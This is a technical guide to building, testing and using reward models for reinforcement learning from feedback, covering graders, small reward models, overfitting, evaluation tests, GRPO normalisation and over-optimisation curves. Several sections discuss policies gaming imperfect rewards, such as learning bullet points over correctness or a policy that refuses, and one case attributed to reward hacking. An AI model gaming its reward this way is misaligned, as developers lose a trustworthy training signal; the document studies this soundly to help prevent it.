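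The grader's labels are enough to train such a model, even without explanations. In *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a small model reason about two answers and pick one. They gave it a reward of 1 for matching the label, 0 for a wrong verdict and −1 for ignoring the required format. Reinforcement learning then made the successful kinds of reasoning more common. Training can also start with imitation. *OSReward* (2026) describes a 9-billion-parameter model that checks whether computer-using agents completed their tasks. The model first learned from explanations written by larger judges, limited to those that ended in the right verdict.

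Wu and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model can either answer immediately or reason first, so the two modes can be compared directly. Across three benchmarks, its accuracy averaged 77.6% without reasoning and 84.2% with it. A verdict took 0.117 seconds without reasoning and 27 seconds with it, about 230 times as long. At those speeds, grading the 1.2 million answers in one of Liu and colleagues' longest runs would take about 40 hours without reasoning and just over a year with it. These timings are for one graphics processor handling one case at a time. Real systems handle many at once, but reasoning still requires generating hundreds of tokens for every answer.

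On JudgeBench, a difficult benchmark of factual and logical correctness, reasoning corrected 26% of the verdicts but made another 18% wrong. Wu and colleagues therefore let the model reason only when its immediate verdict was uncertain. This kept the accuracy and cut the tokens by 22.5%, a modest saving compared with a 230-fold difference.

More training data can provide much of the same benefit. A scalar reward model built on the same 8-billion-parameter base averaged 83.2% on those benchmarks after training on about 20 million comparisons, whereas Wu and colleagues used 20,000. Written verdicts look attractive for a developer who has few grades and can tolerate slow scoring. But high accuracy doesn't guarantee that they will work well as the target of a long training run, as Liu and colleagues' refusing policy shows.

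### How small a reward model can be

Pan (2025), in *Tiny Reward Models*, instead used small models, with 150 and 400 million parameters. They belong to an older family of models that read text in both directions and fill in missing words. Pan gave them two answers and the unfinished sentence "The better option is choice", and trained them to complete it with 0 or 1.

Three 400-million-parameter specialists, one each for chat, reasoning and safety, averaged 86.4% on RewardBench, compared with 91.0% for a reward model with 70 billion parameters. The reasoning specialist beat the large model, by 91.2% to 90.6%, but its score may overstate its ability. Wu and colleagues point out that in RewardBench's mathematics questions the result is often in a box in the correct answer and in a different format in the wrong one, which a small model could learn to spot.

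Chat was the weak point, at 78.8% against 89.7%. This matters because developers most need a learned reward for open-ended conversation. Extra training on conversations raised the figure to 83.9%. A single 400-million-parameter model trained on all three subjects averaged 75.6%, less than specialists with 150 million parameters each.

These models also compare answers instead of scoring them, while RewardBench normally requires a separate score for each answer, so measuring them against the large model is not quite fair. In use, comparing every pair of eight answers in both orders takes 56 passes, while scoring the answers takes only eight. Tiny reward models look usable for a narrow task with a fixed kind of prompt, but the evidence for using them on general conversation is poor.

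### Overfitting and the single pass

Developers usually train a scalar reward model for one epoch (one pass through the data). Cohere reports that a second epoch caused a "catastrophic collapse in performance" because the model had memorised so much of the data.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, illustrate the problem with an example of three answers. The first has a true score of 1 and the other two have 0, so the first should win 73% of its comparisons. Suppose the data contain a thousand comparisons of the first answer with the second, but only one with the third. The third answer has a 27% chance of winning that single comparison. If it does, no other comparison offsets the result, and the loss keeps falling as the third answer's score rises towards infinity. A policy trained on these scores would choose the third answer every time.

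Real datasets rarely repeat an answer a thousand times, but they do contain common and rare kinds of answer, and the rare kinds cause the same problem. Stopping early helps because the first training step changes each answer's score in proportion to its wins minus its losses. The first answer has about 460 more wins than losses, and the third has at most 1 more, so one unlucky label can't give the third answer the highest score.

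Their remedy allows longer training by softening the labels along the way. After each epoch, every label $y$ moves towards the reward model's own prediction:

$$y\leftarrow(1-\beta)\,y+\beta\,\sigma(r_A-r_B)$$

With $\beta=0.7$, the value in their language-model experiments, a label of 1 becomes 0.78 if the model gives the labelled winner a 69% chance. If the model gives it only a 30% chance, the label drops to 0.51, nearly a tie. Depending on the step sizes, well-supported preferences move the scores before their labels fade, while the labels on rare comparisons fade before they can move the scores much. In their equations, the scores and labels stop changing only when every pair is tied, so the method relies on stopping training before the useful labels fade too.

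Zhu and colleagues tested this on reward models with 125 million to 3 billion parameters, using labels from a 6-billion-parameter reward model. Ordinary training began to overfit after one or two epochs, while the loss with softened labels kept falling. Policies trained on the ordinary reward models over-optimised within a few thousand steps, while those trained on the softened-label models kept improving, as scored by the 6-billion-parameter model.

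The larger model supplied both the labels and the reference score, so the experiment covers only reward-model error. It also concerns noise, and smoothing would not remove a consistent bias. An AI grader allows a simpler fix for noise, which is to have it give a probability instead of just picking a winner. If that probability is 0.73, the best reward gap is finite, at about 1, even for a pair that occurs only once.

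Reward models are usually trained for one epoch, but there are exceptions. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained 120 reward models, many of them on GPT-4o's preferences, and eight of the best 18 were trained for two epochs. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) used five epochs for reward models of 70 and 160 million parameters. Extra epochs may also be safe for reward models that write out their verdicts, and *RLBFF* trained its own for three.

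### Settings to fix

The starting checkpoint deserves the most thought. Malik and colleagues used the same preference data to train reward models from different versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The reward model that started from the raw pretrained version scored 64.9 on their benchmark, and the one that started from the version trained as an assistant scored 72.8. Moving from 8 to 70 billion parameters added only 3.3 more points.

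The checkpoint with the best benchmark score may still be the wrong choice for reinforcement learning. When Malik and colleagues used these reward models to train policies, results dropped sharply if the reward model and the policy started from different post-trained versions of the same Llama base. Results also got worse when the reward model's training prompts differed from the policy's. A sensible default is to start the reward model from the policy's own starting checkpoint, or from a larger model in the same family, and to collect grades on the kinds of prompt the policy will train on.

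Learning rates vary widely, and smaller models generally tolerate larger ones.

| Source | Reward model size | Epochs | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* | 70M and 160M | 5 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Pan | 150M and 400M | 1 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ to 9.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Zhou and colleagues | 3B | 1 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Wu and colleagues, immediate verdicts | 4B and 8B | 2 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ and 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
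| Malik and colleagues | 7B to 70B | 1 to 3 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ to 2 × 10⁻⁵ |

For a reward model of 3 to 8 billion parameters, it is reasonable to try a few learning rates between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵, save checkpoints during the first two epochs, and keep the checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out data.

Label smoothing limits the reward model's overconfidence by treating every hard label as slightly uncertain. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports a setting of 0.05. In the simplest version, this turns a label of 1 into 0.95, and training stops widening the gap between the two responses' scores at about 2.9. Smoothing is most useful when the grader gave only hard labels, because it applies the same uncertainty to every pair, while soft labels already include a separate level of uncertainty for each pair.

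The training and held-out sets must not share prompts. If answer A beats B and B beats C in the training set, the reward model can infer that A beats C, so predicting this correctly doesn't show that it can judge new answers. Because each answer appears in several pairs, the model can also overfit within a single epoch. Lambert describes how OpenAI addressed this for its InstructGPT models by putting all the comparisons from a prompt into one batch and averaging their losses.

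Developers should watch the held-out loss as well as the accuracy, since a reward model can become overconfident while still ranking most pairs correctly. A held-out set is no longer fully independent once it has been used to choose a checkpoint, so Zhu and colleagues chose theirs on one set of data and reported results on another. Pairs from the same prompt are not independent either, so it is safest to take one pair from each held-out prompt. About 1,800 prompts are enough to measure an accuracy near 75% to within two percentage points.

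## Testing the reward model before using it

Testing a reward model takes far fewer resources than a failed reinforcement learning run. Most reward model benchmarks report only pairwise accuracy, which does not capture much of what determines whether training will work.

### Pairwise accuracy

The developer takes held-out pairs of answers with a known preference, has the reward model score both answers, and counts how often the preferred answer scores higher:

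$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\,r(x_i,y_i^{+})>r(x_i,y_i^{-})\,\big]$$

Here $y_i^{+}$ is the preferred answer to prompt $x_i$, $y_i^{-}$ is the other answer, $N$ is the number of pairs, and the bracket equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. *RewardBench 2* mostly compares one good answer with three bad ones, so guessing gives 25% instead of the 50% it gives on two-answer benchmarks, and its scores look low beside theirs.

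If the grader supplied the preferences, accuracy measures only how well the reward model predicts the grader's choices. Even knowing how often the grader agrees with people isn't enough to work out how often the reward model does. Suppose the reward model matches the grader on 90% of pairs and the grader matches people on 70%. The reward model could then match people on anything from 60% to 80% of pairs. It reaches 80% if it disagrees with the grader only where the grader is wrong, and 60% if it disagrees only where the grader is right. To measure the actual figure, the developer needs human labels or a correctness check on the same pairs.

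*RewardBench 2* uses labels of that kind where possible. A program checks whether an answer obeyed an instruction such as "Answer without the letter u", and the researchers verified the maths answers by hand. These labels are relevant to intended quality, but the answers come mostly from a pool of 20 models, which is unlikely to include the developer's own policy.

### Does accuracy predict the trained policy?

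In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten 8-billion-parameter reward models on the same preferences, after flipping a different share of the labels for each. They used each model as the reference for the other nine, which gave 90 combinations.

They then optimised an 8-billion-parameter policy against each reward model, using both best-of-n sampling and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers from the unchanged policy and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. They expressed each result as a share of the improvement from optimising directly against the reference.

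More accurate reward models generally gave better results. The rank correlation between accuracy and results, which is 1 when the two orders match, was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. Wen and colleagues call this link weak, which seems harsh, but they also found that reward models with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies. Their ten reward models differed only in random label noise. Reward models with different consistent biases are probably harder to rank by accuracy.

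If reward models made only random errors, accuracy would be enough. Suppose the reward model's score is the true score plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution. For a reward model with accuracy $a$, the share of any gain in proxy score that is also a gain in true score works out as

$$\sin^2\!\big(\pi\,(a-\tfrac12)\big)$$

where $\pi$ is the number 3.14, not the policy. At 75% accuracy, half of every gain is real. At 90% accuracy, about nine tenths is. The true score would rise more slowly than the proxy score but would never fall. With some choices of reference, the best-of-n results of Wen and colleagues looked like this. With others, the reference score dropped as n grew, even though the reward models were about as accurate, so their errors must have included more than independent noise.

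The strongest evidence from human raters comes from Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), who introduced a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. They had nine leading reward models each score 16 answers per prompt from Llama 3.1 8B. They then trained a separate copy of Llama on each reward model's preferences, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that learns from a fixed set of answer pairs. Visitors to the website Chatbot Arena compared the trained models without knowing which was which, and cast about 12,000 votes.

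Of the measures tried, accuracy on a separate set of 16,038 human preferences best predicted the outcome, and the benchmark reached a correlation of 0.77. Because only nine reward models were tested, the 95% interval for that correlation runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.95, without adjusting for the number of measures tried. Scores on the older RewardBench correlated negatively with the votes. Training with four of the nine reward models, including the largest, with 340 billion parameters, did not raise the policy's rating.

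Malik and colleagues compared the two uses in *RewardBench 2*. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the answers chosen by best-of-16. They also ran PPO with 17 reward models, and there the score was useful only for ruling out poor ones. Reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies, except those whose starting checkpoint or prompts didn't match the policy's. These produced worse policies, even though some had top scores and did well in best-of-16.

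The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the policy's improvement was even weaker in a later experiment. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four policies of 1 to 3 billion parameters, each against 13 reward models. The correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

| Study | Reward models | How they were used | Link between accuracy and result |
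|---|---|---|---|
| *RewardBench 2* | 113, of widely varying quality | Best-of-16 | 0.87 |
| Frick and colleagues | 9, all strong | DPO on the starting policy's answers | 0.77 |
| Wen and colleagues | 10, differing in label noise | Best-of-n | 0.75 |
| Wen and colleagues | The same 10 | PPO | 0.61 |
| Shang and colleagues | 13, of varying quality | Reinforcement learning | Below 0.4, sometimes negative |
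| *RewardBench 2* | 17 | PPO | Identifies poor models only |

These results are more consistent than they look, because the methods use the reward model differently. Best-of-n uses it only to rank answers from the starting policy, and accuracy measures how well it ranks. The DPO experiment is similar to best-of-n, because each reward model ranked the starting policy's answers once and was not used again. PPO depends on the size of the score differences as well as their order, and the policy's answers change during training.

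The correlation also depends on which reward models are compared. A high correlation is easy to get when they range from bad to excellent, but a developer usually has to choose between several decent ones. A general benchmark also can't detect a mismatch between a reward model and a particular policy, which was the biggest problem in the PPO runs. Accuracy is therefore useful for rejecting bad reward models but much less useful for choosing among the rest.

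Shang and colleagues tried to improve the measure by ignoring harmless mistakes. If the reward model scores a bad answer above a good one, but still below the policy's average score for that prompt, training will usually make the bad answer rarer. Ignoring such mistakes usually improved the prediction, though not beyond 0.4. They also proved that some errors help. Underrating a common but mediocre answer can keep the policy from settling on it before it finds a better one.

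### An accurate reward model with scores too close together

Accuracy takes no account of how far apart two scores are. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, each step changes the log-weight of an answer $y$ in proportion to

$$\pi(y\mid x)\,\big(r(x,y)-\bar r(x)\big)$$

where $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the policy's probability of writing that answer and $\bar r(x)$ is the average score of its own answers to the prompt. Answers that score above the average become more probable. If all the answers that the policy is likely to write have almost the same score, the second factor is close to zero for each of them, and training barely changes the policy. Researchers call such an objective flat.

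Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that training can be slow even with a perfectly accurate reward model if it gives the policy's answers to a prompt similar scores. The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to the variance of those scores to the power of −1/3, so dividing the variance by 1,000 multiplies the minimum time by ten. The same limit applies to the time needed to improve the answers' true quality.

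In a small example, the prompt again asks for a company that gives back to the community. The policy writes three kinds of answer, and a test set contains those three plus two kinds that the policy almost never writes.

| Answer | Policy's probability | True quality | Score from model 1 | Score from model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | about 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Vague, names no company | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.2 |
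| Names a company, no detail | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.1 |
| Names a company and its donations | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.52 | 0.9 |
| Polished answer from a much larger model | about 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.8 |

Model 1 puts all ten pairs in the right order. Model 2 gets eight right. It wrongly scores the vague answer above the one that names a company, and the fourth answer above the polished one. Model 1 therefore has the higher accuracy, 100% compared with 80%.

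The policy's average score is 0.505 under model 1 and 0.24 under model 2. For the best answer that the policy can already write, the first training step is proportional to $0.1\times(0.52-0.505)=0.0015$ under model 1 and $0.1\times(0.9-0.24)=0.066$ under model 2, which is 44 times as large. Model 2 loses some of that advantage because it wrongly makes the answers that name a company without detail less likely. Across all three answers, true quality still rises eight times as fast at the start with model 2.

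Nearly all of the range in model 1's rewards is between answers that this policy never writes. A stronger policy that often wrote the polished answer would learn quickly from model 1 but learn the wrong lesson from model 2. Razin and colleagues prove more generally that the best reward model depends on the policy.

Multiplying all of model 1's scores by 40 is not an easy fix, because it also multiplies their errors. An error of 0.02 in one score would be enough to reverse the order of model 1's middle answers. In preliminary experiments by Razin and colleagues, rescaling the rewards didn't change the overall pattern.

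Their main experiment used a policy with 2.8 billion parameters and a strong public reward model as the reference. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's answers and other models' answers from UltraFeedback. They also built a sixth, artificial one that ranked every answer exactly as the reference did but gave scores that were closer together. All the scores were on a common scale.

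| Reward model | Variance on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's answers | 0.63 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.56 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on other models' answers | 0.31 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, scores squeezed together | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate model raised the reference score more slowly than less accurate ones did. After one pass through the prompts, the improvement in the reference score had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.51 with accuracy on other models' answers. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These correlations are based on only seven sources of reward, including the reference itself, and the negative correlation is partly due to the artificial model.

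A reward model needs to be accurate as well as have high variance in its scores. In a second experiment with public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own score, but it was inaccurate, and the reference score didn't rise as much. Accuracy also helps in long runs, because with a less accurate reward model the reference score stops rising sooner and may then fall.

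### A run that undid its supervised training

*Training Ethical Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback* (Duarte-Vasquez, Thapa and colleagues, 2026) reports a failure that better testing might have prevented. The team used Flan-T5-XL, which has about 3 billion parameters, as the policy. They first trained a separate model for each of five ethical theories, using labelled examples from a benchmark of moral questions.

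The reward models were based on Pythia-410M. Llama 2 and Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the moral justifications in the training pairs, and Gemini 1.5 Pro also graded them. Reinforcement learning against these reward models then erased nearly all the gains from supervised training. So did a second version in which the open-weight model GPT-OSS scored the policy's answers directly, without a reward model.

| Theory | Reward model scores Gemini's text above Llama 2's | Policy accuracy, untuned | After supervised training | After RL with the reward model | After RL with GPT-OSS |
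|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | 85.7% | 52.0% | 62.7% | 52.3% | 51.3% |
| Virtue ethics | 28.9% | 55.5% | 78.6% | 56.4% | 56.6% |
| Utilitarianism | 64.1% | 33.3% | 96.9% | 32.2% | 33.6% |
| Deontology | 69.4% | 51.2% | 48.5% | 51.9% | 51.4% |
| Justice | 6.3% | 57.9% | 61.5% | 59.5% | 57.0% |

The first column needs care. The test counted Gemini's text as the better answer, and by that standard the reward models for virtue ethics and justice were right only 28.9% and 6.3% of the time. Duarte-Vasquez and colleagues report the inverse figures, 71.1% and 93.75%, because they found that the supposedly worse answers were more detailed. A reward model with 6% accuracy has learned to give the higher score to the answer labelled worse almost every time. The extra detail may explain this, but so would reversed labels. A developer who sees such a figure should find out which is the cause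 before training a policy.

Duarte-Vasquez and colleagues blame a mismatch between the reward models and the policy. The reward models were trained on high-quality text and gave low scores even to the policy's good answers, between 0 and 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 1. They say the policy lacked the capacity to reach the expected standard, so it hacked the reward by going back to generic answers.

Their own measurements don't fit this explanation well. Scores that are low for every answer do no harm. The reward models scored the supervised policy's answers above the untuned model's 69 to 83% of the time, so going back to the old answers should have lowered the reward. The reward did fall after reinforcement learning, when the same reward models scored the policy's answers above the supervised policy's in only 15 to 49% of comparisons. Reward hacking would have raised those scores. Limited capacity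 doesn't explain the loss either, since a policy that learned nothing during reinforcement learning would have kept its 78.6%.

A simpler explanation is that the reward models had not been trained on text like the policy's. They had learned to tell Gemini's writing from Llama 2's, and nobody had tested them on Flan-T5's answers. Their scores for those answers may have been close together and mostly noise. This would explain a lack of improvement, and it fits both the low scores and the poor result Melikidze and colleagues got when they trained a reward model on pairs that always came from the same two models.

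But that doesn't explain why the version with GPT-OSS failed in the same way, since it used no reward model trained on text from Gemini and Llama 2. All ten results after reinforcement learning were within 1.6 points of the untuned model. In deontology, where supervised training had lowered accuracy, reinforcement learning raised it again. A bad reward would be more likely to move the policy's accuracy to a different level than to return it to the original every time.

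The cause is probably in the reinforcement learning stage, which both versions shared. This pattern would appear if training started from the untuned model by mistake, or if the KL penalty measured distance from that model. However, Duarte-Vasquez and colleagues had first used their pipeline on a summarisation task, with a different policy, and got the expected improvement, which is evidence against a fault in this stage. The unfamiliar text was a weakness in the design, but this study isn't good evidence of how much harm such a weakness does.

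### A test procedure

A developer can run four tests on one set of samples, such as 32 answers to each of 500 training prompts. The answers should come from the checkpoint where reinforcement learning will start.

**1. Accuracy on the policy's own pairs.** The grader labels one pair of the policy's answers per prompt, and the reward model's accuracy is the share of pairs on which it prefers the same answer as the grader. With 500 pairs, this estimate is accurate to within about four percentage points. Having people label some of the same pairs also reveals the grader's errors. The reward model's accuracy will usually be lower than on other models' answers. If it is close to 50%, the reward model needs training pairs from the policy.

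The evidence for testing on the policy's own answers is mixed. When Wen and colleagues tested this way, the correlation with PPO results was 0.65, compared with 0.61 for the standard test set, but the correlation with best-of-n results fell. Their experiment used random label noise, which affects a reward model's judgement of all text, so it had little chance of revealing a problem specific to one policy. Grading five answers per prompt instead of two helped slightly more consistently. The reward model's score on its weakest category of prompt is also worth checking, because Frick and colleagues found it more informative than the average.

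**2. Spread of scores for each prompt.** This test divides the standard deviation of the 32 scores for each prompt by the standard deviation for a mixed pool of answers from many models. In the example above, the standard deviation on the policy's answers is 0.007 for model 1 and 0.22 for model 2. There is no established threshold, so the test works best for comparing candidate reward models on the same policy. If the spread is small, the grader can score some of the answers. If the grader also finds them equally good, the policy can learn little from that prompt. Otherwise, the reward model is missing real differences, and pairs from the policy should again help.

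**3. A best-of-n curve.** For n = 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, you draw n of a prompt's answers at random, keep the one the reward model scores highest, and record its reference score. You repeat the draw several times, average over prompts, and plot the result against n. You then plot a second curve for picking the answer with the highest reference score. The reward model's curve should rise most of the way towards the second curve. If it starts to fall as n grows, the reward model is already open to over-optimisation. Frick and colleagues saw this with many reward models on a set of programming problems, where the reference scores came from unit tests.

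The grader can serve as one reference, but the developer also needs a correctness check or human ratings to catch the grader's own errors. Instead of rating all 16,000 answers, people can compare the answer the reward model chose from 32 with a random one for each of 300 prompts, which gives a win rate to within about six points. A good curve doesn't guarantee that the reward model will stay reliable during training, because best-of-32 moves the output distribution by only about 2.5 nats and a long training run can move it much further.

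**4. Edits that change style but not content.** This test adds headings, bullet points, an apology or a confident opening to some of the policy's answers without changing the facts. It also makes the opposite kind of edit, such as changing a correct date to a wrong one while keeping the style the same. Changes in score are measured in multiples of the standard deviation from the second test. If bullet points raise the score by one standard deviation and a wrong date lowers it by a tenth of one, the policy will probably learn to write bullet points long before it learns to get dates right. Having the grader score the same edits shows whether the reward model learned the bias from the grades or acquired it in training. Public benchmarks include some of these edits. RM-Bench varies style and length, and ReWordBench adds typos and paraphrases.

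If a reward model writes out reasons for its verdicts, those reasons can be checked too. In an example from *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a user describes freezing during a presentation. The reward model correctly prefers a sympathetic answer to a clinical one, but the reason it gives is that the sympathetic answer has a bulleted list. Lai, Huang and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro to compare such reasons with reference explanations. For one 32-billion-parameter reward model, the reasons didn't match in 37 to 62% of its correct verdicts, depending on the benchmark. For a 14-billion-parameter model with almost the same accuracy, the range was 20 to 40%. Only the smaller model produced a good policy when used for training.

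## Running the reinforcement learning and limiting how far it goes

A reward model that passes these tests is accurate on the answers the policy writes before training. Reinforcement learning then changes those answers a little at every step, so the test results gradually stop applying. The developer has to decide how to turn scores into updates and how far to let the policy move from its starting point.

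### One GRPO step

Many developers use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO compares each answer with a group of other answers to the same prompt.

Suppose the policy writes four answers to the prompt about a company that gives back to the community, and the reward model scores them 7.1, 6.4, 6.4 and 5.7. The mean is 6.4 and the standard deviation is 0.495. Each answer's advantage is its distance from the mean, measured in standard deviations:

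$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where $G$ is the number of answers in the group. The advantages here are about +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The update makes every token of the first answer more probable in its context and every token of the last answer less probable. The two middle answers have no effect. This is a crude way to assign credit, because a good sentence in the worst answer gets the same push down as the sentences around it. Over many groups, good sentences appear more often in high-scoring answers, and the pushes add up in the right direction.

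The full objective adds two brakes:

$$\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t}\min\!\Big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\Big)\;-\;\tau\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

Here $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in answer $i$, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the updated policy's probability for token $t$ divided by the policy's probability for that token when it wrote the answer. The clip and the KL penalty both limit how far training moves the policy. With $\epsilon=0.2$, raising a good token's probability from 0.10 to 0.12 increases the objective, but raising it further does not increase it any more. The clip matters only when the developer makes several updates from the same answers. DeepSeek made one update per batch, so the clip had no effect.

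Dividing by $|y_i|$ reduces the per-token penalty on long bad answers. An advantage of −1.41 comes to −0.014 per token over 100 tokens, but only −0.0035 per token over 400. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that GRPO's bias can make incorrect answers progressively longer, and proposes a corrected version called Dr. GRPO (for "done right"). A reward model that overrates length would make the lengthening worse.

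GRPO simplifies PPO by removing the value model, an additional network that PPO trains to predict an answer's score from the text so far. PPO bases each token's advantage on how the outcome compares with that prediction. The value model is usually about as large as the policy, so it takes a lot of memory and computation. It is also hard to train, because it must make a prediction at every token while the reward model scores only finished answers. GRPO avoids these problems, but the policy has to write several answers to every prompt. DeepSeek used 64 per question for its 7-billion-parameter policy, with a learned reward model. GRPO also makes the KL penalty a separate term in the objective, whereas PPO normally subtracts it from the reward token by token. DeepSeek set the KL coefficient to 0.04.

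### When the scores bunch together

Now suppose the four scores are 6.41, 6.40, 6.40 and 6.39. The standard deviation is 0.007, and the advantages are again +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. If the reward model's typical error is 0.1, these differences mean nothing, but the policy learns from them as strongly as it learned from the first group.

Razin and colleagues showed that training is slow when a reward model gives all of a policy's answers similar scores. Dividing each prompt's scores by their standard deviation removes that slowness by enlarging the differences between them, but it enlarges the reward model's errors by the same factor. This factor grows during training if the policy settles on one kind of answer, because the scores then move closer together.

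Correctness checks largely avoid this. If every reward is 0 or 1 and the group has eight answers, the standard deviation is either zero or between 0.33 and 0.5. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* that dividing by a nonzero standard deviation then changes the relative size of updates by at most a factor of 1.51. With a reward model, the standard deviation of the scores has no such lower limit above zero.

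Li and colleagues trained small models to recommend films, using Reddit threads in which several people had answered the same request. In one version, the reward for a film was the share of people who had suggested it. Training divided each list's advantage by the standard deviation of rewards in its group. As a result, when only one list in a group contained a hit, a film named by one person in 40 produced the same advantage as a film named by all 40. One 3-billion-parameter policy trained this way became unstable after about 850 steps, when its KL divergence rose from 0.6 to 47. They call this a worst case, because a different model trained normally once they controlled the length of its lists. In their 2-billion-parameter runs, dividing by the standard deviation improved results.

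The main variants of GRPO differ in how they treat this number, as *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) explains. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, Dr. GRPO doesn't, and DAPO changes which groups contribute to the update. Another option is to subtract the group's mean but divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch. The table compares three of these methods for the two groups above, assuming a batch standard deviation of 0.5.

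| Scores in the group | Divide by the group's deviation | No division | Divide by the batch's deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.1, 6.4, 6.4, 5.7 | ±1.41 | ±0.70 | ±1.40 |
| 6.41, 6.40, 6.40, 6.39 | ±1.41 | ±0.01 | ±0.02 |

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, tested these choices on mathematics with policies of 4 and 8 billion parameters. On easy problems, where most groups had nearly identical rewards, training was more stable and effective without dividing by the group's standard deviation. They recommend subtracting the group's mean and dividing by the batch's standard deviation. Lambert notes that no longer dividing by the group's standard deviation gives less weight to prompts where one answer succeeds and all the others fail, although these may be among the most useful.

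That drawback applies mainly to correctness rewards. With a learned reward model, a small spread in scores more often means that the model can't distinguish between the answers, so dividing by the batch's deviation looks like the better default. However, the direct evidence comes from mathematics and film recommendations, and a developer could reasonably try both methods.

### How quality changes as the policy moves

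Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to measure carefully how far a policy can be optimised against a reward model before its outputs get worse. Asking people to rate outputs at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They scored pairs of the policy's answers with this model and always labelled the higher-scoring answer as better. They collected 100,000 of these comparisons, kept a tenth for testing, and trained reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each of these reward models, using the 6-billion-parameter model's score as the reference.

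The 6-billion-parameter model was therefore the grader, and the experiment measures only reward-model error, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge.

They used two kinds of optimisation, PPO without a KL penalty and best-of-n sampling. For best-of-n, the KL divergence has an exact value if no two answers tie:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

To see why, rank all the answers the policy could write by their scores, and let $u$ be the share that score below a given answer. Keeping the best of $n$ samples multiplies that answer's probability by $n\,u^{\,n-1}$. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the chosen answers, and the average of $\ln u$ for the best of $n$ is $-1/n$. The divergence is therefore 1.8 nats for best-of-16 and 5.9 for best-of-1,000. Even best-of-60,000, the largest that Gao and colleagues tried, reaches only about 10.

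Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence, and set the starting policy's average reference score to zero. The reference score $R$ then closely followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(a-b\ln d)$$

The coefficient $a$ describes the initial gain and $b$ describes how quickly further optimisation erodes it. Both depend on the reward model and the optimisation method. The best-of-n formula is especially credible because the researchers chose it using results up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The RL formula has an infinite slope at zero, so it can't be right for very small movements.

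Setting the derivative to zero gives the peaks. For best-of-n, $a-2bd=0$, so the peak is at $d=a/2b$ and its height is $a^2/4b$. The gain is gone at $d=a/b$, which is four times the KL divergence of the peak. For RL, $a-b\ln d-b=0$, which gives

$$d_{\text{peak}}=e^{\,a/b-1},\qquad R_{\text{peak}}=b\,d_{\text{peak}}$$

and the gain is gone at $d=e^{a/b}$. That is $e$ times the distance $d$ of the peak, or about 7.4 times its KL divergence.

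For example, in an RL run with $a=0.6$ and $b=0.25$, the reference score peaks at $d=e^{1.4}=4.06$, a KL divergence of about 16 nats. It returns to zero at $d=e^{2.4}=11.0$, a divergence of about 122 nats.

| KL divergence in nats | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 122 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference score | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 1.01 | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0 |

The top of this curve is broad. Stopping at half the ideal KL divergence loses only 5% of the gain, and stopping at a quarter loses 16%. Going to four times the ideal loses 37%, so a developer who doesn't know where the peak is should prefer stopping too early to stopping too late. The curve applies only if the reference score rises at first, and in some runs it never rises.

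The peak's position is very sensitive to $b$. If a better reward model lowers $b$ from 0.25 to 0.20 and $a$ stays the same, the peak moves from 16 to 55 nats and its height increases by almost half.

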